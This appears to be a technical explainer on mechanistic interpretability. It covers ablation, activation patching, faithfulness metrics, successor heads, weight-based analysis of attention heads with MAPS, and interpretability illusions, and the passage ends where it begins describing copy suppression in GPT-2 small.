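# Evidence That a Language Model Mechanism Holds Beyond the Dataset It Was Found On

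## What would it mean for a mechanism to hold on all inputs?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers guess what each part of a trained model does, then check the guess by interfering with that part. They often report a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that they claim carries out some behaviour. To find a circuit in a language model, they usually write a set of very similar prompts, because extra differences between prompts make the measurements harder to interpret. Many of these datasets come from *templates*, fixed sentences with slots for different words. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used 15 templates for prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary".

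The field aims to explain more than such sentences. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. A circuit found on 15 sentence frames might also correctly describe how the model processes a newspaper article or a page of code, or it might be correct only for those frames. A mechanism is *input-general* if its description stays correct on every input where the mechanism is active, including inputs that were not used to find it.

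### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*. Later components read from the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

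An *attention head* moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) *layer* transforms each token's stream separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an *unembedding matrix* to get one score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit compared with the others, the more probable it is as the next token.

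A head's work splits into two halves. The QK half (for query and key) determines where the head looks: it scores each earlier token against the current one and converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV half (for output and value) determines what the head writes, given where it is looking. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ puts on token $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix. The QK half enters only through $A$.

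This split affects the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues looked at one-layer models in which a single head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The QK half can direct attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep". But the OV half receives only "keep", so it has to promote "mind" and "bay" together, and the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This follows from the matrices, so nobody has to test those phrases on the model to know it.

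Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives the *effective OV circuit*, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which the head promotes or suppresses one output token when it attends to one source token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. In deeper models, however, a head in layer 10 reads a stream to which many other components have already added, so the bare token vector is only a stand-in for its real input. Wang and colleagues used the stream after the first MLP layer instead.

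### Ablation and patching

To *ablate* a component is to replace its output with something else and measure what the model loses. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a fixed offset. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Their reference sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names, so a component's average output could still signal that a name comes next, but not which one.

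It is also possible to swap in the component's output from one particular other prompt. Researchers call this *activation patching*, or resample ablation when the aim is to destroy information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through the steps with a question about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
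2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's output with the saved value.
3. See how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The experiment finds components that handle the difference between the two prompts. It misses any component that responds identically to both, perhaps one that represents the fact that the answer is a place. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model stores the language.

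The direction of patching also matters. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If an output needs both component A and component B, breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect. Real models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so a component can look unimportant under ablation even if it normally contributes much to the behaviour.

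The choice of replacement value also partly determines which task the circuit is for. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Swapping in an activation from another input preserves them, so the output doesn't change and the connection is left out. Each result is correct for a different definition of the task. This is a problem for circuits found on templates, because a circuit that passes a mean-ablation test may depend on anything the template holds constant, and those things vary outside the template.

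### The faithfulness score

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure $m$ is the *logit difference*, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one ("Mary" minus "John"). Let $G$ stand for the intact model, $C$ for the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated. *Faithfulness* is then

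$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

Take an invented model with $m(\varnothing) = 0.5$. Several helpful heads together add 4.2 to the logit difference, and one head that works against the correct answer subtracts 0.7, so $m(G) = 4.0$. (Real effects don't add up this neatly.) A circuit with helpful heads worth 2.8 has $m(C) = 3.3$ and scores

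$$f = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

Including all the helpful heads and leaving out the opposing one raises the logit difference to 4.7 and $f$ to 1.2, so the circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain. A circuit containing only the opposing head gives $m(C) = -0.2$ and $f = -0.2$. The most misleading case is a circuit with helpful heads worth 3.5 and no opposing head. It scores exactly 1 even though it omits a sixth of the helpful contribution and all of the opposing one. Opposing heads are common enough that Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem in judging circuits.

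Whether a faithfulness score of 1.2 is better than 1.0 depends on what the score is meant to measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers used "faithfulness" both to find the parts that help performance and to find every part with a measurable effect, good or bad. For the first purpose, they use the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, where higher is better. For the second, they use the area between that curve and 1, where zero is best.

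Averaging can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two prompts, the full model scores 6 and 1, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. The circuit halves the effect on the first prompt and doubles it on the second. Averaging the scores and then dividing gives 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, while dividing first and then averaging gives 1.25. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst case as well as the mean. Some papers also leave out the empty-circuit baseline and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which would change 0.80 to 0.825 in the first example.

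### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher finds a head that seems to copy names. There are at least three things the researcher might go on to claim:

- *Effect claim*: on these prompts, the head copies the right name and this raises its logit.
- *Role claim*: the head copies names whenever it is active.
- *Task claim*: the model works out who receives the drink through this head.

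Ablation and patching directly support claims about a component's effect. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, an intervention shows that changing a component changes some measure of behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the component is *the* mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of input.

Even an effect claim has a condition hidden in it, because the experimenter normally changes one component and leaves the rest alone. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this can miss. Let $a$ be the output of an upstream head and $b$ the output of a downstream head that normally follows it as $b = ma + c$. Patching the upstream head moves the pair along that line. Patching the downstream head leaves $a$ at its usual value $a_0$. Now take any hypothesis about how the two heads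 affect the logits and add a multiple of

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The extra term is zero in every one of these experiments, so the old and new hypotheses fit the data equally well, but they predict different results when both heads change independently. The proof covers idealised connections. In the trained models examined, patching one head at a time did give weak evidence about such interactions. But a new kind of prompt changes many components at once, and a claim that a mechanism is general must hold in that situation.

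A role claim covers inputs that nobody has examined. For example, one role claim is that "successor heads" promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", wherever such items occur. Claims like this need a definition of "active" that doesn't assume the claim is true. A head produces some output at every position, so the researcher has to set a threshold, for instance on how strongly the output affects the logits. If "active" just means "faced with inputs like the ones in the dataset", the role claim becomes only an effect claim. Heads can also have several unrelated functions, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and a narrow dataset may reveal only one of them.

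For a task claim, the researcher has to account for other routes the model might use. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own but explains only half of the mechanism. They therefore propose a *completeness* test, which removes the same components from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. If the proposed explanation includes only the first circuit, removing that circuit's components leaves nothing of it, but the full model still produces the answer through the second.

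Later work suggests the problem is more general. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that preserving a behaviour under ablation never singles out one circuit, since the result also depends on the extraction method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, add that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation, so a mismatch between two circuit diagrams isn't proof of two mechanisms. Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake two mechanisms for one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the standard procedure averages each connection's importance over all prompts and returns a single circuit, even if the model handles half the prompts one way and half another.

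A role claim can be true where the task claim is false. For example, a head may copy names reliably across all text but contribute little to this task.

### Two ways to be wrong

When a mechanism fails to hold on new inputs, the problem may be in the model or in the researcher's description of it. Suppose the person receiving the drink always comes first in the dataset's sentences, as Mary does in the example above. A model could get every prompt right by repeating the first name. This would be a *dataset-specific heuristic*, a rule that gives the right output on the studied prompts but not across the wider task. Real image models have used such heuristics. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on networks that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

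But the model might instead follow the proper rule and pick the name that occurs only once. The two rules give the same answer on every example in this dataset, so a researcher who sees a head attend to the first name could easily describe it as "copies the first name". That description would fail on other inputs, even though the model's rule would still work. The background discussion in *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses the term "interpretability illusions" for explanations that look faithful on the data used to find them but fail elsewhere.

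Swapping the names at the start of the sentence, so that John comes before Mary, distinguishes the two models. The shortcut model now wrongly answers "John", while the general model still answers "Mary" but no longer fits the researcher's description. Any test on new inputs should therefore record both whether the model answers correctly and whether the proposed circuit still accounts for its answer. A low faithfulness score alone doesn't show whether the model or the description failed. A correct answer alone doesn't show that the mechanism is general, because the model may have switched to another mechanism for the new prompts or may be using a large collection of narrow rules.

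### Four tests

In *weights-based analysis*, a researcher infers what a component does by multiplying its weight matrices, without running the model on prompts. For an attention head, this usually means examining the effective OV circuit, a table of how attending to each token would change the logit of every output token. If the table shows copying for nearly every name in the vocabulary, the researcher can rule out that the copying was specific to the names in the dataset. The table can't show how often the head attends to names, or whether the rest of the model uses what the head writes.

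*Ablation over ordinary text* uses a broad sample of the kind of text the model trained on instead of constructed prompts. The researcher compares the damage from removing the whole head with the damage from removing only the part of its output that the description covers. This can rule out the possibility that the head plays the reported role on the template but mainly does something else. It is a weak check on rare situations because they barely affect the average.

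*Prompts outside the original template* keep the task but present it differently, for example with another word order, an extra person, or a new subject. They can reveal a shortcut in the model or a gap in the description, but only if someone thinks of the right variation. A stricter test measures *transfer*. The researcher takes the circuit found on one set of prompts, measures its faithfulness on a second set for the same task, and compares the score with that of a circuit found directly on the second set. Without that comparison, a low score might only mean that the second set is hard to explain with any small circuit.

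*Replication* means finding the same mechanism in a separately trained model. It draws on the universality hypothesis, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as the idea that analogous features and circuits recur across models. Attention head numbers won't match between two models, so a researcher has to say first what should carry over. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses this problem. A successful replication can rule out that the mechanism was a quirk of one training run. It is less direct evidence about other inputs, because two models trained on similar text can learn the same shortcut, and two researchers who use the same template can misdescribe both models in the same way.

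## Can a head's function be read from its weights?

Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, continues "If this is January, the next is" with "February". Many components could contribute to that answer in that sentence. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for a mechanism less tied to the wording. They studied successor heads, which are single heads whose weights turn one item in a series into the next.

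### The successor score

Their test follows one path through the model, from a source token to the output logits:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

This is the effective OV circuit, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Adding the first MLP layer, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$, brings the input closer to what the head receives when the model runs.

The researchers collected eight ordered series: the numerals 1 to 200, the number words "one" to "twenty", the words "first" to "tenth", the letters of the alphabet, and the days and months, both in full and abbreviated. Days and months wrap around, so "Monday" follows "Sunday". A head passes the test for a source token if it raises the true successor more than any other member of the same series. The *successor score* is the share of tokens for which the head passes, and a head must score above one half to count as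 a successor head.

In this small example with invented numbers, each row shows how much each day's logit changes when the head attends to the day at the left of that row.

| Source | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Thursday | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Sunday | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

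The head passes on Monday and Sunday but fails on Thursday, where Saturday narrowly beats Friday. If it passes on the other four days, its score for this series is 6/7, or about 0.86. The score doesn't depend on the winning margin or on words outside the series, so the head would still pass on Monday even if attending to "Monday" raised "morning" by 5.

Numerals also dominate the average, making up 200 of the 294 listed items if each is counted once. A head could therefore score above one half by incrementing only numerals. Gould and colleagues also broke the score down by series for the best heads in Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, which helps show whether those heads increment other series too.

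Successor heads appear in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though no head in GPT-2 Large passed. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scored eight times as high as the next-best head. These results all rely on the weight score. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, later ran a successor task on three other models but chose heads by where they attend.

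The first MLP layer could do the incrementing, with the head only passing the answer along. To check this, the researchers used a tool that estimates a model's prediction from an early layer, and applied it right after the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. The estimate was the successor less than 1% of the time, and was usually a common continuation, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday". The head therefore does seem to do the incrementing.

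### Last digits

The successor score describes the head's output for a given input. To learn how the head produces that output, Gould and colleagues studied L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B in detail. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the first MLP layer's output for items in ordered series, mostly numerals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few active features out of a larger set. For each numeral, they deleted the features one at a time and noted which deletion most reduced the probability of the successor.

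Numerals with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature. On average, the most common feature in each last-digit group accounted for 58.5% of the group's numerals. The researchers call the resulting ten directions *mod-10 features*, $f_0$ to $f_9$. The feature $f_2$, for example, is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "second", "twelve" and "February".

The 58.5% share leaves many exceptions, and sparse autoencoders can produce features that reflect the method more than the model. The researchers therefore looked for the same structure with a linear classifier. They trained it on numerals alone to predict the last digit, then tested it on number words, months, days and Roman numerals. It got 94 of 102 right, and its directions were similar to the autoencoder's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71.

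They also edited the features. If $f_5$ and $f_7$ really carry position, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{"fifth"})) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

should act like "seventh", and the head should answer "eighth". ($k$ is a scaling factor.) It did. When the edit moved an item up its series, this kind of arithmetic worked in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

Attempts to move an item down mostly failed. For example, replacing $f_5$ with $f_3$ in "35" gave high logits to "43" rather than "33". The head's weights favour later items in the series over earlier ones, even when the immediate successor is excluded, and this bias outweighs the edit. The mod-10 features have no such bias, so the head must use some other numerical information, which the researchers did not identify.

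Steering with the features failed entirely on days and letters, and three of the classifier's eight errors were Friday, Saturday and Sunday. The mod-10 description seems to be at fault, since the head increments items in series that the description doesn't explain. Later work supports this. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families all encode numbers as combinations of waves with various periods, so a pattern that repeats every ten numbers may be only part of the code. Their wave-based classifier recovered six of seven days and eleven of twelve months, each held out in turn. It missed only Monday and January, the first items, which they attributed to a limitation of the classifier. They didn't test successor heads, but their result makes it less likely that days lack a readable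 order.

### An unseen series

Gould and colleagues had left Roman numerals out of their eight series and could therefore use them as a test. They did this in two experiments, with rather different results.

In one, they computed the successor score on Roman numerals for heads they had already found. Many heads scored well, including those in every Pythia model tested, all with at least a billion parameters. The head in the original Llama-7B scored poorly. So for most of these models, the function extended to a series that had not been used to select the head.

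The other experiment tested the stronger claim that the model stores an item's position separately from the series it belongs to. The researchers learned two linear maps that split each vector into a position part and a series part that add up to the original. Combining the position of "II" with the series of "Monday" should then give "Tuesday". When they decoded the combined vectors directly, every answer was right except those involving I, V and X, which are also letters. The method treated "I" as the ninth letter.

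They then passed the combined vectors through the successor head. "II" and "Monday" should give "Wednesday", but the top answer was "Third", which has the right position but the wrong series. Accuracy on Roman numerals was 0.125, compared with 0.90 on held-out pairs from the familiar series. Guessing would give about 0.001, so some of the structure survived. The researchers suspect that their position map also picks up traces of the original series, which direct decoding ignores and the head amplifies. If so, the low score is evidence more against their way of splitting the vectors than against the head. It also shows that a representation can look clean when decoded directly and still cause errors when another part of the model uses it.

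### The same head on ordinary text

None of this establishes what L12H0 does most of the time. To find out, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large and varied text collection, and ablated the head at every position. They replaced its contribution to the final logits with its average but let later components receive the original output, which isolates the head's direct effect. They then sorted the positions where ablation made the model worse at predicting the next token by what the head appeared to be doing there.

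Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms, for instance "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". In other cases it promoted a later item that wasn't the immediate successor, or copied an earlier token. Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these descriptions.

The exact shares depend on the method. When the researchers let the ablation affect later components too, succession fell to 27%, and the four named behaviours together covered only about 54%. The labelling criteria are also fairly loose. A case counted as succession if one of the five tokens the head attended to most was in a series and the correct next token was its successor, which doesn't prove that the model reached the answer this way. Succession was still the largest of the four in every version that included the direct effect.

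The researchers also tested the converse, whether text that needs incrementing relies on this head. In all 64 passages with numbered lists that they collected, ablating L12H0 lowered the correct logit more than ablating any other head. They describe the head as necessary for numbered lists, which is a stronger claim than the test supports, because a model may be able to do without even its most influential head. But the result is good evidence that the function found in the weights matters in real text.

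The acronyms are the harder result for weights-based analysis, because reading the weights can show that a head does one thing without showing that it does only that. The successor score examines only items in ordered series, so even a perfect score would not show that the head does something else with "Microsoft Test Manager". Searching the rest of the matrix might help, but each entry has a single source token, and an acronym depends on several words at once.

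### Twenty functions in six models

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extends the approach from one function to many. Its method, MAPS, scores every head in a model for a chosen relation between tokens. The paper tests 20 relations, including country to capital, adjective to comparative, word to first letter and English to Spanish. The six models are GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

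For each relation $R$, they assembled a list $D_R$ of pairs of source $s$ and target $t$, such as "France" and "Paris". A head's score is the share of pairs for which the target is among the $k$ tokens the head promotes most when it attends to the source:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(s)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the target is in the top $k$ and 0 if it isn't. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. Copying relations used a stricter $k$ of 1 or 3. Applying the same rule to the most suppressed tokens finds heads that suppress a target, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the logits of names it attends to.

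This test is harder than the successor score in one respect, because the target has to outrank nearly the entire vocabulary and not just the other six days. It is much easier in another, because Elhelo and Geva say a head implements a relation if it scores at least 15%. Their country list for GPT-2 has 43 pairs, so seven correct capitals are enough. To check whether heads might reach 15% by chance, they ran the test on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 xl, five did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. The threshold separates trained heads from noise, but a head that "implements" a relation may have only a modest tendency to match the pairs or may get nearly all of them right.

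They then compared the weight scores with what the heads do when the model runs. They inserted each source word into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about England", and recorded which tokens each head promoted at that word. From this they calculated a second score for each head on the same scale, once with the head forced to attend only to the source word and once with its attention left free. The table gives the correlation across heads between the weight score and each of these two scores.

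| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, forced | free | Pythia 6.9B, forced | free | GPT-2 xl, forced | free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Copying any word | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

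The drop from "forced" to "free" occurs because the head attends to other words. The drop is small for capitals and often large for copying. In Llama-3.1 8B, the weights predict name copying equally well in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation for last letters falls to 0.36. No head in that model scored above 0.27 on last letters, so there was less of a function to detect.

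Only three heads in Llama-3.1 8B passed the threshold for name copying, and a few extreme heads can produce a high correlation even if the scores predict little about the rest. The prompts are also simple templates, and a correlation of 0.95 on "This is a document about" doesn't show how the head behaves in a court ruling. The method did work for words that the tokeniser splits into pieces. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention condition, the correlation for these words was either higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower.

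### Removing the heads that the weights pick out

A head can have the right weights for a relation and still not affect the model's answers. Elhelo and Geva therefore gave the models prompts that require a given relation, such as "The capital of France is", and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
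|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, name copying | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

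The result is clear for capitals in Pythia 12B. Removing the high-scoring heads eliminated the ability, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Accuracy on the control tasks, which used other relations, stayed at about 0.9. The result is less clear for comparatives, because removing those heads also cut accuracy on control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

In the Llama models, removing the high-scoring heads often had little effect. Llama-3.1 70B answered just as well without 154 heads that scored high for pronouns. Perhaps the model can reach the answer in other ways, or perhaps it uses those heads in other situations. We can't tell which explanation is right from either the experiment or the weights.

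Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B passed the 15% threshold for capitals, but the experiment removed 75, including many with lower scores. It shows that the high-scoring heads matter as a group, but provides much less evidence about any one of them.

Elhelo and Geva also compared their scores with the name-copying circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small, using one template of sentences about Mary, John and a drink. MAPS recovered all three main name-copying heads and both main heads that suppress names. It also found 21 more name-copying heads, six of which the earlier work had listed as backups. Tracing a circuit on one template evidently identifies the heads that the model uses for that task, while reading the weights identifies heads that could copy a name if they attended to one.

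Like L12H0, many of these heads have more than one function. Of the GPT-2 xl heads that passed for at least one relation, 38% passed in more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). In Llama-3.1 70B the figure was 11%. These numbers cover only the 20 relations on the list, so they probably understate the overlap.

To look beyond the list, Elhelo and Geva had GPT-4o examine the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and describe any pattern. It reported a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and human judges agreed with it about whether a pattern was present in 80% of cases. It found patterns in 60 to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20 to 60% in the early and final layers. Early heads may work with information that doesn't correspond to output words, in which case a table of output words wouldn't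 show what they do.

### When the head attends

When the model runs, the attention weight scales each entry in the effective OV circuit. The invented head from earlier raises "Tuesday" by 3.1 when it attends only to "Monday". If it puts 2% of its attention on "Monday", the 3.1 entry contributes about 0.06.

The weights that determine where a head attends can be read too. For a model made only of attention layers, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) builds a second table from the query and key matrices, showing how strongly each token attracts attention from each other token. But attention weights must sum to one, so how much attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens in the passage. "Monday" might attract nearly all of a head's attention in one sentence and very little in another that contains a token with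 a stronger attraction.

The query and key weights can also reveal conditions that a summary of the attention pattern leaves out. L4H11 in GPT-2 small normally attends to the previous token. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that, in the sentence about John's drink, some edits to components of the head's query and key weights had their greatest effect on attention from "went" to "John". The proposed explanation is that the head detects a word that follows a name, which would be a narrower role than attending to any previous token.

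Some relationships between heads can be read from the weights without any prompts. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the middle layers of three small character-level models. Kundu had removed the embedding and unembedding matrices, so nobody could build a table of tokens. Claude could calculate with the remaining matrices but could not run the network. Claude had to find the *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed the earlier occurrence. It found them mainly by working out which heads read the output of which others.

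In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had identified by running the full model, but for two of the models it also named neighbouring heads with low measured scores. In the model trained on Python code, it never found the strongest previous-token head, because it had concluded that such heads must be in layer 0. When asked what each model had been trained on, it answered "English" every time, although one was trained on Python and another on Japanese written in Latin letters. Claude could therefore recover a known type of mechanism from the matrices, but not the kind of text the mechanism was used on.

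### What other layers add

The head's real input at token $j$ is $x_j = t_j + r_j$, where $t_j$ is the token after the first MLP layer and $r_j$ is everything that other components have added since. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the head, the effect on the logits is

$$W_U W_{OV}\, x_j = W_U W_{OV}\, t_j + W_U W_{OV}\, r_j$$

The weight table contains only the first term on the right. Suppose the invented head attends to "Monday" in a sentence about a class that meets every other day. The table gives Tuesday 3.1 and Wednesday 1.9. If earlier layers have added information that contributes −1.0 to Tuesday and 0.8 to Wednesday, the totals are 2.1 and 2.7, and the head now favours Wednesday even though its weights are the same. Elhelo and Geva's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Even with attention forced onto the source word, the correlations in Llama-3.1 8B ranged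 from 0.95 for names down to 0.44 for the places where people work. Their formula also leaves out the head's constant terms, which could account for some of the gap.

In an attention-only model, a researcher can at least follow the added terms through a series of matrix products. MLP layers prevent this because they are non-linear, so no fixed matrix describes them for every input. One response is to replace each MLP layer with a *transcoder*, a network that produces nearly the same output from a small number of active features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) introduces WeightLens, which interprets those features from the weights without a dataset. The paper notes that WeightLens captures context-dependent features poorly.

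Even in models with simpler weights, a weight can look meaningless to a researcher who considers only single tokens. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines models in which most weights are zero, so that each remaining one is easier to study. One weight belongs to a circuit that closes quotation marks in computer code. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so no rule based only on the current token can predict when the weight matters. The best such rule scored −0.98 on the study's interpretability measure, but the weight became interpretable once the rule could also refer to nearby tokens.

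A single head may also be the wrong unit to examine. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces that add up to the originals. They trained the split so that, on any given input, only a few pieces matter and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. For example, attention to the previous token was spread across multiple heads.

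Both the successor score and MAPS could miss a function shared in this way, since each head might hold too small a part of it to reach the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues' method avoids that problem, but it has to run the model on text to find which pieces matter when. Its results therefore depend on the choice of text, and avoiding that dependence is one of the main reasons to read a head's weights directly.

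## How much of a head's work on ordinary text can one explanation cover?

The choice of text can change what a part of a model seems to do. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that turns sentences into vectors. They ran large collections of sentences through the model and looked at the ten that activated each neuron most. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In online novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection suggests a convincing explanation that fails on the other two.

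Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions in BERT's vector space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit.

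Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and each has its own most extreme sentences. Within a single collection, about a quarter of the pairs of a neuron and a common word had a consistent relationship, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Such a relationship held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs.

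They advised testing explanations on several datasets. But broad text doesn't help much if the researcher still looks only at the strongest examples. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes inspecting the ten most prominent features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and warns that one prominent role can hide others. Finding that a head's ten features fit together is therefore only weak evidence that it has a single role, though a single role can be ruled out if they don't.

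A better test measures how much of the head's total effect the explanation covers. For the successor head in Pythia-1.4B, the share was 38.2% on passages from The Pile. The most thorough test so far was on L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small.

### Copy suppression

L10H7 first attracted attention because it seemed to make the model worse. In the sentences about Mary, John and a drink, it lowers the logit of the correct name. On random tokens repeated in the same order, it lowers the token that should come next. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed that it does the same thing in both cases:

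1. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head lowers the word's logit.

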